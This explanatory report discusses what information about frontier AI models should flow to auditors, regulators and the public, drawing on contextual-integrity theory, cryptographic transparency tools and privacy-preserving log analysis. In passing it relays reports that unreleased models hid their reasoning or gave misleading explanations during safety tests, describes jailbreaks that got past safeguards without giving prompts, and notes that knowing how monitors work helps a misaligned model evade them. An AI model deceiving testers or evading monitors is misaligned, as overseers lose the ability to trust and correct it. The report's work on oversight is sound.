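# Which Information About Frontier AI Systems Should Flow to Auditors, Regulators and the Public

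## Who holds information about frontier models and who asks for it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer is the company that trains it. The best-known developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. By training, testing and running a model, a developer learns things that nobody else knows, such as what data the model was trained on, which dangerous tasks it can carry out, what people use it for and what has gone wrong. Governments, independent experts, customers and ordinary users need some of this information to judge how risky the model is. But some of it would expose users, help attackers or reveal trade secrets if it reached the wrong people.

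An information flow is a particular kind of information passing from a sender to a recipient on particular terms. A developer that sends a test result to a regulator in confidence creates a different flow than if it posted the same result on its website. Laws, contracts and company policies on disclosure are decisions about which flows should exist.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence for governments and lists the imbalance of knowledge between developers and outsiders among the main obstacles to managing AI risk, alongside gaps in the science. Developers cannot yet reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer, and their tests can miss dangerous abilities. So even full disclosure would only give outsiders the developer's own understanding, which is poor in places.

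### What a developer knows

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list more than thirty sources of information that an outside checker might consult, from the model itself to casual conversations with staff. Most of what the developer holds falls under eight headings:

- Model weights: the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that make the model work. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's protections.
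- Training data: the text, images and other material the model learned from, with records of where the developer got it and how it filtered it.
- Evaluation results and transcripts: an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The result is the score or finding, and the transcript is the full record of what the testers asked and what the model did.
- Safeguard designs: the workings of the measures that should prevent harm, such as a classifier, a program that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones.
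- Deployment logs: records of how people used the model, including their prompts, the model's answers and the actions it took.
- Records of internal deployment: what the model does inside the company that developed it, often before or without a public release. It may write code for the next model, or generate that model's training data.
- Incident records: accounts of occasions when a model caused harm or came close to it, when a safeguard failed, or when an intruder got in.
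- Governance papers: board minutes, release checklists, risk assessments and decision logs, from which a reader can work out who approved what and on which grounds.

Outsiders can learn a little of this themselves. Anyone with an account has black-box access to the product, which means they can send queries and read the answers. White-box access means being able to inspect a model's internals, including its weights. It requires the developer's consent unless the developer has published the weights.

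Black-box testing by customers also reaches only the models on sale. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models more powerful than their public ones, and that some of these had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations during safety tests. The account, relayed in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (2026), draws on more than two dozen sources, but readers cannot check it. A sceptical university cannot afford to train its own copy to check either. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

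The remaining information is what developers choose, or are legally required, to hand over. They usually do so in a system card, a public report issued with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards can be long and informative, but Kumari (2026) reported in November, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing behind them still happens inside the companies. According to Brundage and colleagues, published material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell from it whether the developer softened or left out bad findings.

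### Who asks, and what each can do with an answer

An auditor is an outside party that checks a developer's models, practices or claims. The term here includes people who call themselves evaluators or assessors, as well as embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer. Auditors have technical skill and promise confidentiality, so they can examine material that nobody would publish. An auditor who works with several developers can also compare them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of David Rein, a staff member at the non-profit auditor METR, who spent three weeks attacking a subset of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. He found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. But an auditor without legal powers needs the developer's agreement and can examine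 only what the contract allows.

Recent state and EU laws require companies to give regulators some reports, and regulators can penalise companies that break the rules. Their weak point is staffing. Most governments struggle to hire and keep people who could make sense of a raw transcript, and a regulator gains little from receiving ten thousand pages it cannot interpret.

Security agencies know things about attackers that developers do not. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments and bring knowledge of intelligence and cyber operations. CyberScoop reported that government testers with deeper access to Anthropic's systems found a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past a model's safeguards) so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the flaw. Governments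 can lose this kind of access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test new models from either company, and noted that Anthropic had declined for the second time within a month.

Other developers are an unusual recipient of risk information because they are competitors, but only they can fix the same flaw in their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on how firmly they commit to sharing risk information with their peers and with governments. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each got 90% for saying what they would share and with whom. Seven of the twelve got 25% or less. The scores cover only commitments, and a developer with a vague policy may still share information when something goes wrong, but outsiders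 cannot count on it.

Business customers decide whether to use a model in a hospital, a bank or their own product, and on what terms. Few could investigate a frontier model themselves. Brundage and colleagues argue that a shared, independent assessment would spare each customer that work and give insurers a basis for setting prices.

Researchers can test whether the methods themselves work well, which people with a release date to meet have less time to do. For example, experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, but a researcher who knows nothing about a model's training data cannot tell whether its developer filtered it, or how well.

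The public can stop using a product, vote, complain or sue. People often want information that affects them directly. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of three groups of generative AI stakeholders, all three gave high ratings to citations, sources and information about privacy. Participants wanted to know how companies access, keep and use what people type, especially when it is personal. They also asked who the companies are accountable to, which technical disclosures cannot show.

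### Reasons for sharing

The simplest reason to ask for this information is to check developers' claims. A developer gains from releasing a model early and also decides whether it is safe enough to release, so its safety staff are under pressure to approve it. Outside testing has already found problems that developers fixed before launch. Careful developers also have an interest in being checked, because if nobody can verify safety claims, a careless competitor can make the same claims at lower cost.

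Sharing also lets regulators enforce the law, because they cannot act on a breach they never hear about. Charnock and colleagues add that a published safety policy gives officials a written record against which they can later judge a developer's conduct. Third, sharing lets developers warn each other about weaknesses. They build and protect their models in similar ways, so a weakness in one is often present in several, and the first company to find it can alert the others before they discover it through an accident.

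The last reason is to help the public and lawmakers make informed choices. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found the industry opaque about how it acquires data, how it tests models before release, what it does for safety and security, and what effects its models have after release. They argue that more openness on these points would let consumers, voters and future lawmakers make better-informed decisions. Under their "trust but verify" approach, companies, which have most of the expertise, manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and someone independent checks it. Ziosi (2026) takes up the same approach, which California had by then written into law, in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer. The report describes how lawmakers may lock in bad rules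 if they act early or leave people unprotected while they wait for proof, a wait that better information shortens.

### Reasons for withholding

Developers have four good reasons to keep things back, and they apply to different material.

Users' privacy is the main reason to guard deployment logs. People write about their illnesses and quarrels and enter their employers' documents, and they do not share this information for auditors to read.

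Trade secrets cover a much wider range of information, including the data mix, training methods and how the company divides its computing power. A competitor that learned of a new training run months before release would benefit. Charnock and colleagues also point to a harm that would affect everyone, since other developers might follow if they learned that one had moved a large share of its computers to automated AI research. A related worry is that when auditors serve several developers, what they learn at one company may influence what they say at the next.

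Dual-use information can serve both protection and attack, so the reason to withhold it is that it could help attackers. Details of a dangerous capability are the standard example. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Even the questions and answer key of a biosecurity test may contain knowledge that should not circulate.

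A narrower danger is that disclosure could weaken safeguards. Knowing how a classifier or an internal monitor works makes it easier to get past, both for a human user and for a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Charnock and colleagues think that a developer can usually describe the general training methods that shape a model's behaviour without revealing any specific vulnerability, but that describing the monitoring set-up may well reveal one.

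The list does not include embarrassment, though it clearly plays a part in what companies withhold. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate grounds for saying little about training data, but observe that this silence can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies. Concern about reputation can still be a reasonable argument against mandatory publication, because a developer that must publish whatever it finds may avoid looking too hard, and then nobody learns anything. In response, Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep some reviews confidential, so that the public learns less but the examination is franker. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the reviewer can speak up when the findings are bad.

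### Why "transparent or secret" is the wrong choice

Suppose a developer tests whether its safeguards stop a model from helping someone produce a dangerous pathogen, and finds that the model gives useful help after testers reword the request.

The developer should give the public, the regulator and the auditor different information about the failure, rather than publishing everything or nothing. Full transcripts would show readers both the rewording that got past the safeguard and the biological information the model gave. If the developer published nothing, customers wouldn't know about the failure, other developers would leave the same gap open, and the regulator wouldn't know that a law may apply. The public may need to know only that the safeguard failed and whether the developer has repaired it. A regulator needs to know how severe the failure was, including how much the answers would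 have helped a person without training, how many users had access and for how long. The auditor needs the transcripts to check whether the failure was as mild, and the repair as complete, as the developer claims. That independent check is also the main reason for the public to believe what it is told.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for audit reports in general. The company's board, its relevant executives and in some cases regulators would get the full text. Other staff and other government bodies would get a lightly redacted version. Everyone else would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

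A real case from November 2026 involved bombs and power grids rather than biology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of the US Congress, tried to get help planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The GAO published this result but did not say which product had given which answers. It also withheld the prompts and methods because they could help others repeat the experiment, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) explains.

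The public version is enough for a senator who wants to hold hearings, but it is of little use to a business choosing between the four products. Naming them might have misled more than it helped, since the GAO gave different products different scenarios and agreed that it had run too few trials to compare them. OpenAI argued that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators and their outside research had supplied. It also said that it had rerun the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and had generally got more refusals and safer answers. Readers of the public report cannot judge either claim, but an auditor with both sets of transcripts could do so without publishing the prompts.

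## Contextual integrity and structured transparency

If the public, a regulator and an auditor are to get different versions of the same finding, someone has to decide who gets which version and why. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, can help with this decision. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the social context in which it occurs. Structured transparency means carrying out the decision by designing each flow so that the recipient learns the answer needed and as little else as possible.

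### Privacy as appropriate flow

Contextual integrity is the idea that anyone who gathers information or passes it on should follow the norms of the context it came from. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, developed it to address surveillance in public. Many people object to a camera that records a person walking down a street, even though any passer-by can see the same thing. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that the leading theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers in such cases.

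The 2004 article describes norms of appropriateness, which cover what people may reveal in a given setting, and norms of distribution, which cover where the information may go afterwards. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) gives the example that it is appropriate for patients to tell a doctor about their physical condition but not their salary.

Contextual integrity draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who saw society as separate spheres, such as the market, politics and health care, and argued that an advantage in one should not bring an advantage in another. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla's *Regulatory CI* gives the example that great wealth should not lead to better medical care or more political power. Nissenbaum applied the same idea to information.

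Nissenbaum (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that people can share information without losing privacy. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor loses none, because the doctor should receive such information. Her theory differs from the common view that privacy means secrecy, under which every useful exchange of information would reduce privacy. People assume this when they talk about trading privacy for security. She also rejects "notice and choice", the system under which a website may do almost anything with people's data once they have clicked to agree.

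In this theory, a context is a part of social life with its own roles, activities, norms and purposes. Health care has physicians and patients, examinations and diagnoses, and aims such as curing disease and preventing contagion. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she had earlier underemphasized purposes, which she now regards as the essence of a context. She admits that people argue about purposes. They may agree that health care should prevent and cure disease but disagree about which matters more.

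The norms can be laws or customs. Tax authorities require people to report their earnings, and landlords expect to see a tenant's finances, but colleagues don't usually ask each other what they earn.

### The five parameters

A complete norm about information specifies five things:

- Subject: the person the information is about.
- Sender: the person or body that passes it on, and in what role.
- Recipient: the person or body that gets it, and in what role.
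- Information type: for example a diagnosis, a school grade or a salary.
- Transmission principle: the terms on which the information passes.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of these. Nissenbaum's 2010 book *Privacy in Context* gives confidentiality as a leading example. Others include reciprocity (information passes both ways), need, entitlement, compulsion and sale. Transmission principles can be elaborate. For example, under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, a search may require a warrant, which a judge grants only if the police show probable cause.

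People who leave out a parameter can miss an important change. Passers-by on a street can see who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching footage from a street camera. The camera's owner may overlook this and say that nothing has changed, since anyone could already see the people walking past. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about court records. Putting a courthouse's paper files on the web leaves the information the same but changes who receives it and on what terms. She also cites two large survey experiments that she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short descriptions of data practices. Their answers depended on all five parameters, and when a description left one out, people interpreted it in different ways.

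*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2006) puts some of the theory into formal logic. Ordinary access-control software mainly records who may open which file. The paper's norms also refer to whom the information is about and to past and future actions. For example, a US health privacy rule sets a condition on the past by letting a provider show patients their own psychotherapy notes only if the psychiatrist has already approved. A promise of confidentiality restricts what the recipient may do in the future.

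Anupam Datta, a co-author, later urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for how the recipient uses the information. By 2019 she was increasingly persuaded, partly because a firm can buy another firm and get data that the two could not lawfully have exchanged. The same could happen in AI if a developer bought a company that audits its competitors.

### How to judge a new flow

Nissenbaum treats a practice that breaks an established norm as a prima facie violation, meaning that it is suspect until someone gives a good enough defence of it. The evaluator then compares the old practice with the new one in three ways:

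- Interests: who gains from the change and who loses.
- Ethical and political values: what the change does to fairness, autonomy, freedom of speech and the like.
- Purposes of the context: whether the change helps or hinders what the context is for.

Contextual integrity differs from most debates about privacy by considering purposes as well as interests and values. For example, an employer might want medical records to hire the healthiest applicants. Someone who looked only at interests would weigh the employer's gain against the patients' loss. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid them. Their health then suffers, and so may the health of people around them, which defeats the purpose of health care.

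The same reasoning can go against the patient. Doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials, whether or not the patient agrees. The 2010 book defends this exception as supporting the values of health care itself, rather than as a general trade of one person's interests for another's.

### One transcript sent two ways

Consider again the developer whose model gave useful help with a dangerous pathogen after testers reworded their request. The developer could send the full transcript to a government institute in confidence, or it could post the transcript online.

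| Parameter | Confidential copy to the institute | Public post |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | No person. The transcript is about a model and its safeguard | The same |
| Sender | The developer, as the company responsible for the model | The same |
| Recipient | Government staff who test models | Anyone, including attackers and other developers |
| Information type | The wording that got past the safeguard, and the model's answer | The same |
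| Transmission principle | In confidence, to check the failure and the repair | No conditions |

Only the recipient and the transmission principle differ between the two columns. Labeling the transcript "sensitive" therefore doesn't determine whether the developer may send it, because the label applies equally in both.

The next step is to compare the two flows. The confidential copy lets the institute check how serious the failure was and whether the repair works, though the developer risks embarrassment and perhaps a penalty. With the public post, other developers could look for the same weakness and researchers could check the developer's account, but anyone who wanted the model's help with a pathogen could copy the wording.

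A short summary would still be enough for most of the public. The purpose of safety testing is to find weaknesses and fix them before someone exploits them. The confidential copy serves that purpose, while a post before the repair works against it. The case for publishing the wording is stronger after the repair, but the biological information in the model's answer stays dangerous however well the developer has fixed the safeguard.

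The table also helps in assessing what the institute does with the transcript later. If the institute gave it to an intelligence agency, the recipient would change, and the institute would have broken its promise of confidence unless the terms allowed the transfer. But if the institute kept the transcript and used it for something else, such as getting past the safeguards of a foreign company's model, none of the five parameters would show this unless the original terms restricted use, which is the gap Datta pointed out.

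### Does the theory work for information about models?

Nissenbaum wrote about personal information, so the first row of the table fits AI systems poorly. A test result such as "this model can write working attack code" is about a model and has no data subject. One could enter the developer as the subject, but a company's interest in its trade secrets differs from a patient's interest in a diagnosis.

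A developer's consent to share a test result differs from a patient's consent to share a diagnosis, because the patient is the person with the most at stake, while the developer is a company with a product to sell. The five parameters also leave out the people whom misuse of the model could injure. The evaluator considers them only afterwards, when asking whose interests are affected, so anyone who stops at the parameters will overlook them.

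AI auditing also has few settled norms. For centuries, medical professionals have sworn to keep their patients' secrets, so a breach is easy to recognize. AI auditors' access varies by contract, so there is often no established practice against which to compare a new flow of information.

One way around this is to borrow norms from an older context with similar actors and information. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) describes how scholars did this for internet search engines, which they compared to public libraries. For AI testing, the norms depend heavily on the comparison chosen. A comparison with software security would favor keeping the transcript confidential for a while, because people who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell the maker first and publish once it is repaired. A comparison with science would favor publishing it, since scientists are expected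 to publish their methods so that others can repeat the work.

Nissenbaum offered another method in 2019, after encountering many new practices that had no reasonable counterpart. The evaluator can describe the flow using the five parameters and then directly assess interests, values and purposes. This suits AI better, but it loses some of the theory's strength because the evaluator can no longer rely on an established norm tested by years of use and argument.

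More then depends on the purpose of an AI audit, and people disagree about that purpose. If it is to help a developer fix its model, the findings should be frank and can stay private. Customers choosing between models need published results they can compare. A regulator enforcing a law needs evidence that can withstand a challenge from the developer's lawyers. So for information about models, the theory is more reliable for describing a flow fully than for judging whether it is appropriate.

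### The charge that the theory favours existing practice

Because the theory treats any departure from an established norm as suspect, it seems to protect whatever people already do. Nissenbaum raises this objection in her 2010 book, where she calls the theory as first stated "inherently conservative". She replies that the presumption in favour of the old practice can be overcome, and that the evaluator should prefer a new practice if it better serves the purposes and values of the context.

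Nissenbaum starts from existing norms because she thinks they usually reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She knows that critics will call this naive, since a practice may have lasted only because it suits powerful people. She replies only that she hopes a careful evaluation is as likely to expose an unfair convention as to show the value of a good one.

The case for the presumption is weaker in AI. In much of current practice, developers decide what outsiders see. This came about mainly because developers have the information, so it is hard to call it a long-settled compromise. A regulator who demanded full transcripts would break with the practice, but might well do more to serve the purpose of protecting people. The reply that appeals to purposes therefore works quite well here, as long as developers are not the only ones who define those purposes.

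Diamantis doubts that such an evaluation would go well in court. He imagines a neutral judge applying the theory to a dispute between a company that wants data and a person who wants privacy. Each step is open to argument, and the company has more money, better lawyers and more experience of similar cases. He predicts that, over many cases, companies would reduce what counts as private. For example, a library would probably break its norms by giving a reader's borrowing history to outsiders, so a search engine that shares search histories is suspect too. But Google could win if it persuaded the judge that sharing them helped people with their research.

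This is a prediction, because most US privacy law still relies on notice and choice. Diamantis also accepts that every other theory may be worse. He cites earlier critics who objected that careful analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions. Both worries apply to AI, where a developer can present almost any refusal to share information as a safety measure.

To make the evaluation less vague, Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla propose that regulators draw up a causal model of a flow, showing who learns what, what they are likely to do with it, and how this affects the social good at stake. Regulators would then check the model against evidence and change the rules if they weren't working. Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that obtained the data of 87 million Facebook users without their consent. The good at stake was voters' autonomy.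 They concede that such goods are hard to measure. Protection against a rare AI disaster would be even harder to measure, because there are few past cases.

### What financial audits can and cannot teach

Financial auditing is an older context with settled norms for a similar problem. A company listed on a stock exchange publishes its accounts with an auditor's opinion on whether they are fairly presented. The auditor's working papers, which record what it examined, asked and concluded, are confidential. Investors get a judgement they can use, and the company can show the auditor its contracts and payroll without showing them to competitors. In many countries an oversight body can inspect the working papers, so a careless auditor can't always use confidentiality to conceal poor work.

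Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI audits, with a full report for a few recipients and a summary for everyone else. But an accountant can keep the published opinion short because accounting standards give it a fairly fixed meaning, so readers of a clean opinion know roughly what the auditor checked and against which rules. There is no equally settled standard for an opinion that a model is "adequately safeguarded". For now, an AI auditor would have to publish more about the audit's scope and methods than an accountant does, or readers couldn't tell how much to rely on the opinion.

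If an accountant's working papers leak, the main victim is usually the company, whereas a leaked transcript from an AI audit could help someone attack people who have nothing to do with the developer. Companies also commonly pay their own financial auditors, who have sometimes approved fraudulent accounts, and AI auditing could easily have the same weakness.

The accountant also has to see the private records to check them, so each new checker is one more party that could misuse what it sees. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the similar example of a tax auditor, who has to inspect a company's cash flows in detail to find out whether there was fraud. The paper is about how to check something while seeing less of it.

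### How structured transparency works

Trask and colleagues assume that people have already decided who should know what, when, and what they may do with it, and look for ways to enforce that decision. They refer readers to Nissenbaum on which flows are desirable. The aim of enforcing such decisions is much older than computers. A secret ballot lets officials count the votes without learning how each person voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

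They describe three problems that get in the way:

- The copy problem: once someone has a copy of some information, the sender has no technical means of controlling what they do with it.
- The bundling problem: useful information is often hard to separate from other information. A driving licence proves that a customer is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows their name and address.
- The recursive oversight problem: an overseer who checks that nobody misuses the information could misuse it too, and then someone has to watch the overseer.

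*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, a Centre for the Governance of AI report by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, adds an edit problem. A sender can change information before passing it on, and the recipient may not notice. For example, a customer might be told that an auditor has approved a model that the developer has since altered.

Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five components, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose three developers want to know their total number of serious incidents last year, but none will reveal its own number. Developer A had 4, B had 7 and C had 1. Each splits its number into three random shares that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

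| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's incidents | 15 | −9 | −2 | 4 |
| B's incidents | −3 | 20 | −10 | 7 |
| C's incidents | 8 | −12 | 5 | 1 |
| Column total | 20 | −1 | −7 | 12 |

Each developer adds up the shares it holds and announces only the column total. The three totals add up to 12, which is the right answer, and nobody has sent its own number to anyone. (Real systems use much larger random numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that one share on its own gives nothing away.)

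Input privacy means that others can process information without seeing it, and the developers have achieved that here. Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the result to the inputs, which this calculation doesn't ensure. A and B could share their counts, subtract their combined 11 incidents from the total of 12, and learn that C had one. The developers could make this harder by adding a little random noise to the result. This is the usual method in differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data.

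Input verification lets people check where the information came from and whether it has the properties the sender claims. The calculation has no input verification, so C could have had nine incidents and entered one. Output verification lets people check the processing, for instance whether B added up its column correctly. Flow governance covers who can change the arrangement, for example by asking for monthly totals or letting a fourth company join.

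### Tools for testing a model

Both sides of an AI audit can have secrets. The developer wants to protect the model's weights, and a government institute testing the model may want to protect its questions about biological weapons. The five components would work as follows in such a test.

| Component | What it means in the test | Possible tools |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The institute doesn't see the weights, and the developer doesn't see the questions | Secure enclaves, encrypted computation |
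| Output privacy | Nobody can reconstruct the weights or questions from the results | Differential privacy, strict limits on which results come out |
| Input verification | The institute tests the model that customers use | Digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Output verification | The agreed test runs without changes | Signed records of the code that ran, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Flow governance | Neither side can change the terms alone | Controls that need several parties' approval |

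A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip designed to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. The developer could load the model into the enclave, the institute could load its questions, and only the agreed score would come out. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and rely on nobody finding a flaw in the design.

Encrypted computation requires less trust in hardware. With homomorphic encryption, a computer works on encrypted data and produces an encrypted answer without decrypting the data. With secure multi-party computation, several parties each hold a share, as in the incident example. According to Trask and colleagues, homomorphic encryption takes heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while multi-party computation needs less computing but many more messages between the parties. These demands are a serious obstacle for a frontier model,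 which already needs a great deal of computing to answer ordinary questions.

Signed records are much easier. A developer can compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and the auditor can sign a statement that it tested the model with that fingerprint. Trask and colleagues describe methods for signing messages as robust, fast and proven at large scale, though people seldom use them. Bluemke and colleagues suggest a public registry of models and audits, where customers could check whether the model they are using is the one the auditor approved.

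To connect the answer a customer receives to that fingerprint without publishing the weights, the developer would need something like a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. In the bar example, a customer could prove that they were old enough to drink without showing their date of birth.

A simpler kind of structured transparency, black-box access, is already common. The developer doesn't have to share copies of the model, and can withdraw access if the model turns out to be dangerous. Bluemke and colleagues count this as a solution to the copy and bundling problems. But it usually protects only the developer, because the developer can see every question the auditor asks.

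The report describes one real project that went further. The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes brought together Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand. Outside researchers were to use PySyft, an open software library for this kind of work, to audit the companies' recommender systems, the models that choose what to show each user. Bluemke and colleagues wrote before the audits took place, so they report only a plan. Even a successful trial would be limited evidence that the approach works for frontier models. Researchers can learn a lot about a recommender from statistics on what it shows to whom, but someone usually has to read a chatbot's answer to judge whether it would help a terrorist.

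### What the tools cannot settle

Even with better tools, people still have to decide which flows to create. Trask and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model on people's online activity with perfect encryption and differential privacy, then uses what it learns to manipulate them. These people are worse off even though none of their data leaks. Similarly, a developer could give a regulator cryptographic proof that its model passed a test, even if the test was too easy. The people who design the system choose the questions, and their interests may differ from those of the people who depend on the answers.

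The copy problem also never disappears completely, because an auditor who reads the wording that gets past a safeguard can remember and repeat it. Trask and colleagues say that technical tools can reduce the harm from copying only in combination with legal and social measures, so a confidentiality agreement is still necessary.

Trask and colleagues warn that some privacy tools could also make it harder to hold people to account, with a risk of money laundering, voter manipulation and algorithmic discrimination if there are no other safeguards. If an enclave releases only a score, nobody can go back to the transcript when a later accident casts doubt on the score. The parties could keep an encrypted copy of the transcript that opens only when several of them agree, but they would have to choose the keyholders in advance, and a developer with a veto could block access.

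The tools work best when the auditor knows exactly what to ask. The auditor can then write a fixed set of questions and receive only a score. Much useful auditing is less predictable. An investigator who attacks a system, as David Rein did at Anthropic, often chooses what to try next after studying the result of the last attempt. If the tools release only pre-approved results, the auditor may never see the odd detail that would have led to the problem.

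## Deployment logs and the privacy of users

The transcript in the pathogen example came from testers and exposed nobody's private life, but deployment logs come from real users. A log contains the prompts and answers, any documents people attached, and usually the account and the time. Some models also work as agents, carrying out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. An agent's log shows the commands it ran, the pages it opened and the files it changed.

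Auditors and regulators want logs because tests before release cover only what the testers thought of. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes what Anthropic found in the logs of its chatbot, Claude. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they were a spam operation. The logs also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer's desktop, its staff used the logs to look for harms they hadn't predicted.

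### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose a user writes that she is the only vet in her village, that she has been drinking since her husband left, and that she wants to know whether she must tell the licensing board. Software can delete her name and phone number, but a neighbour who read the rest would still recognise her and learn about her drinking. Deleting her job and village would help, but the software would have to work out which harmless details together identify someone, and each deletion leaves an auditor with less to study.

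In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name. New York Times reporters identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Chatbot conversations tend to reveal more than searches because people explain their situation. OpenAI has made a similar argument in court, contrasting listening to a whole private discussion with catching five seconds of it, according to the French news report *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance* (2026).

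Anthropic checks the usage data it shares with researchers against three criteria for anonymous data, which it took from draft guidelines of the European Data Protection Board. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists them:

- No record isolation: no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- No linkage: nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
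- No inference: nobody can use the data to reach a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

The vet's conversation fails all three tests even without her name in it. Any large batch of raw conversations would contain others like it, so developers who publish studies of their logs release summaries and counts instead.

### From conversations to summaries

Anthropic built Clio so that its staff could study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. It works in five steps:

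1. Extraction: a model processes each conversation and answers a set question, such as what task the user wanted done, with instructions to leave out private details. The vet's conversation might become "advice on professional licensing".
2. Clustering: software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups called clusters.
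3. Minimum group size: Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Without the second condition, one person who wrote about the same illness two hundred times could fill a cluster alone.
4. Description: a model writes a title and a short summary of each cluster, again with instructions to omit private details.
5. Leak check: a model grades each summary for private information, and Clio removes those that fail.

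Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. They did not offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which they considered difficult to provide for a tool that produces detailed text.

Anthropic also uses Clio, with weaker privacy protection, to catch people who break its rules. These runs omit the minimum group size and the leak check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A regulator who hears that a developer uses a "privacy-preserving" tool should therefore ask which kind of use the developer means.

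OpenAI took a simpler approach a year later. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. A program removed identifying details, models then sorted the messages into categories the team had fixed in advance, and no researcher read any of them. The study found that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier.

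Fixed categories are easier to protect than free text, since a category called "writing" can't contain anybody's diagnosis. However, they can't reveal a use that nobody put on the list, and Clio is meant to find such uses. The OpenAI study also left out deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who had opted out of model training or given their age as under 18. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of economics and privacy, but a safety regulator would probably want to know most about the children and the banned users.

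Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, the non-profit auditor, and research groups at Stanford and Oxford chose the questions. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, and received only summaries and counts. The researchers could publish what they liked, subject to Anthropic's review for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations people handed Claude consequential tasks, such as legal or financial questions, which earlier research had suggested they would mostly keep for themselves.

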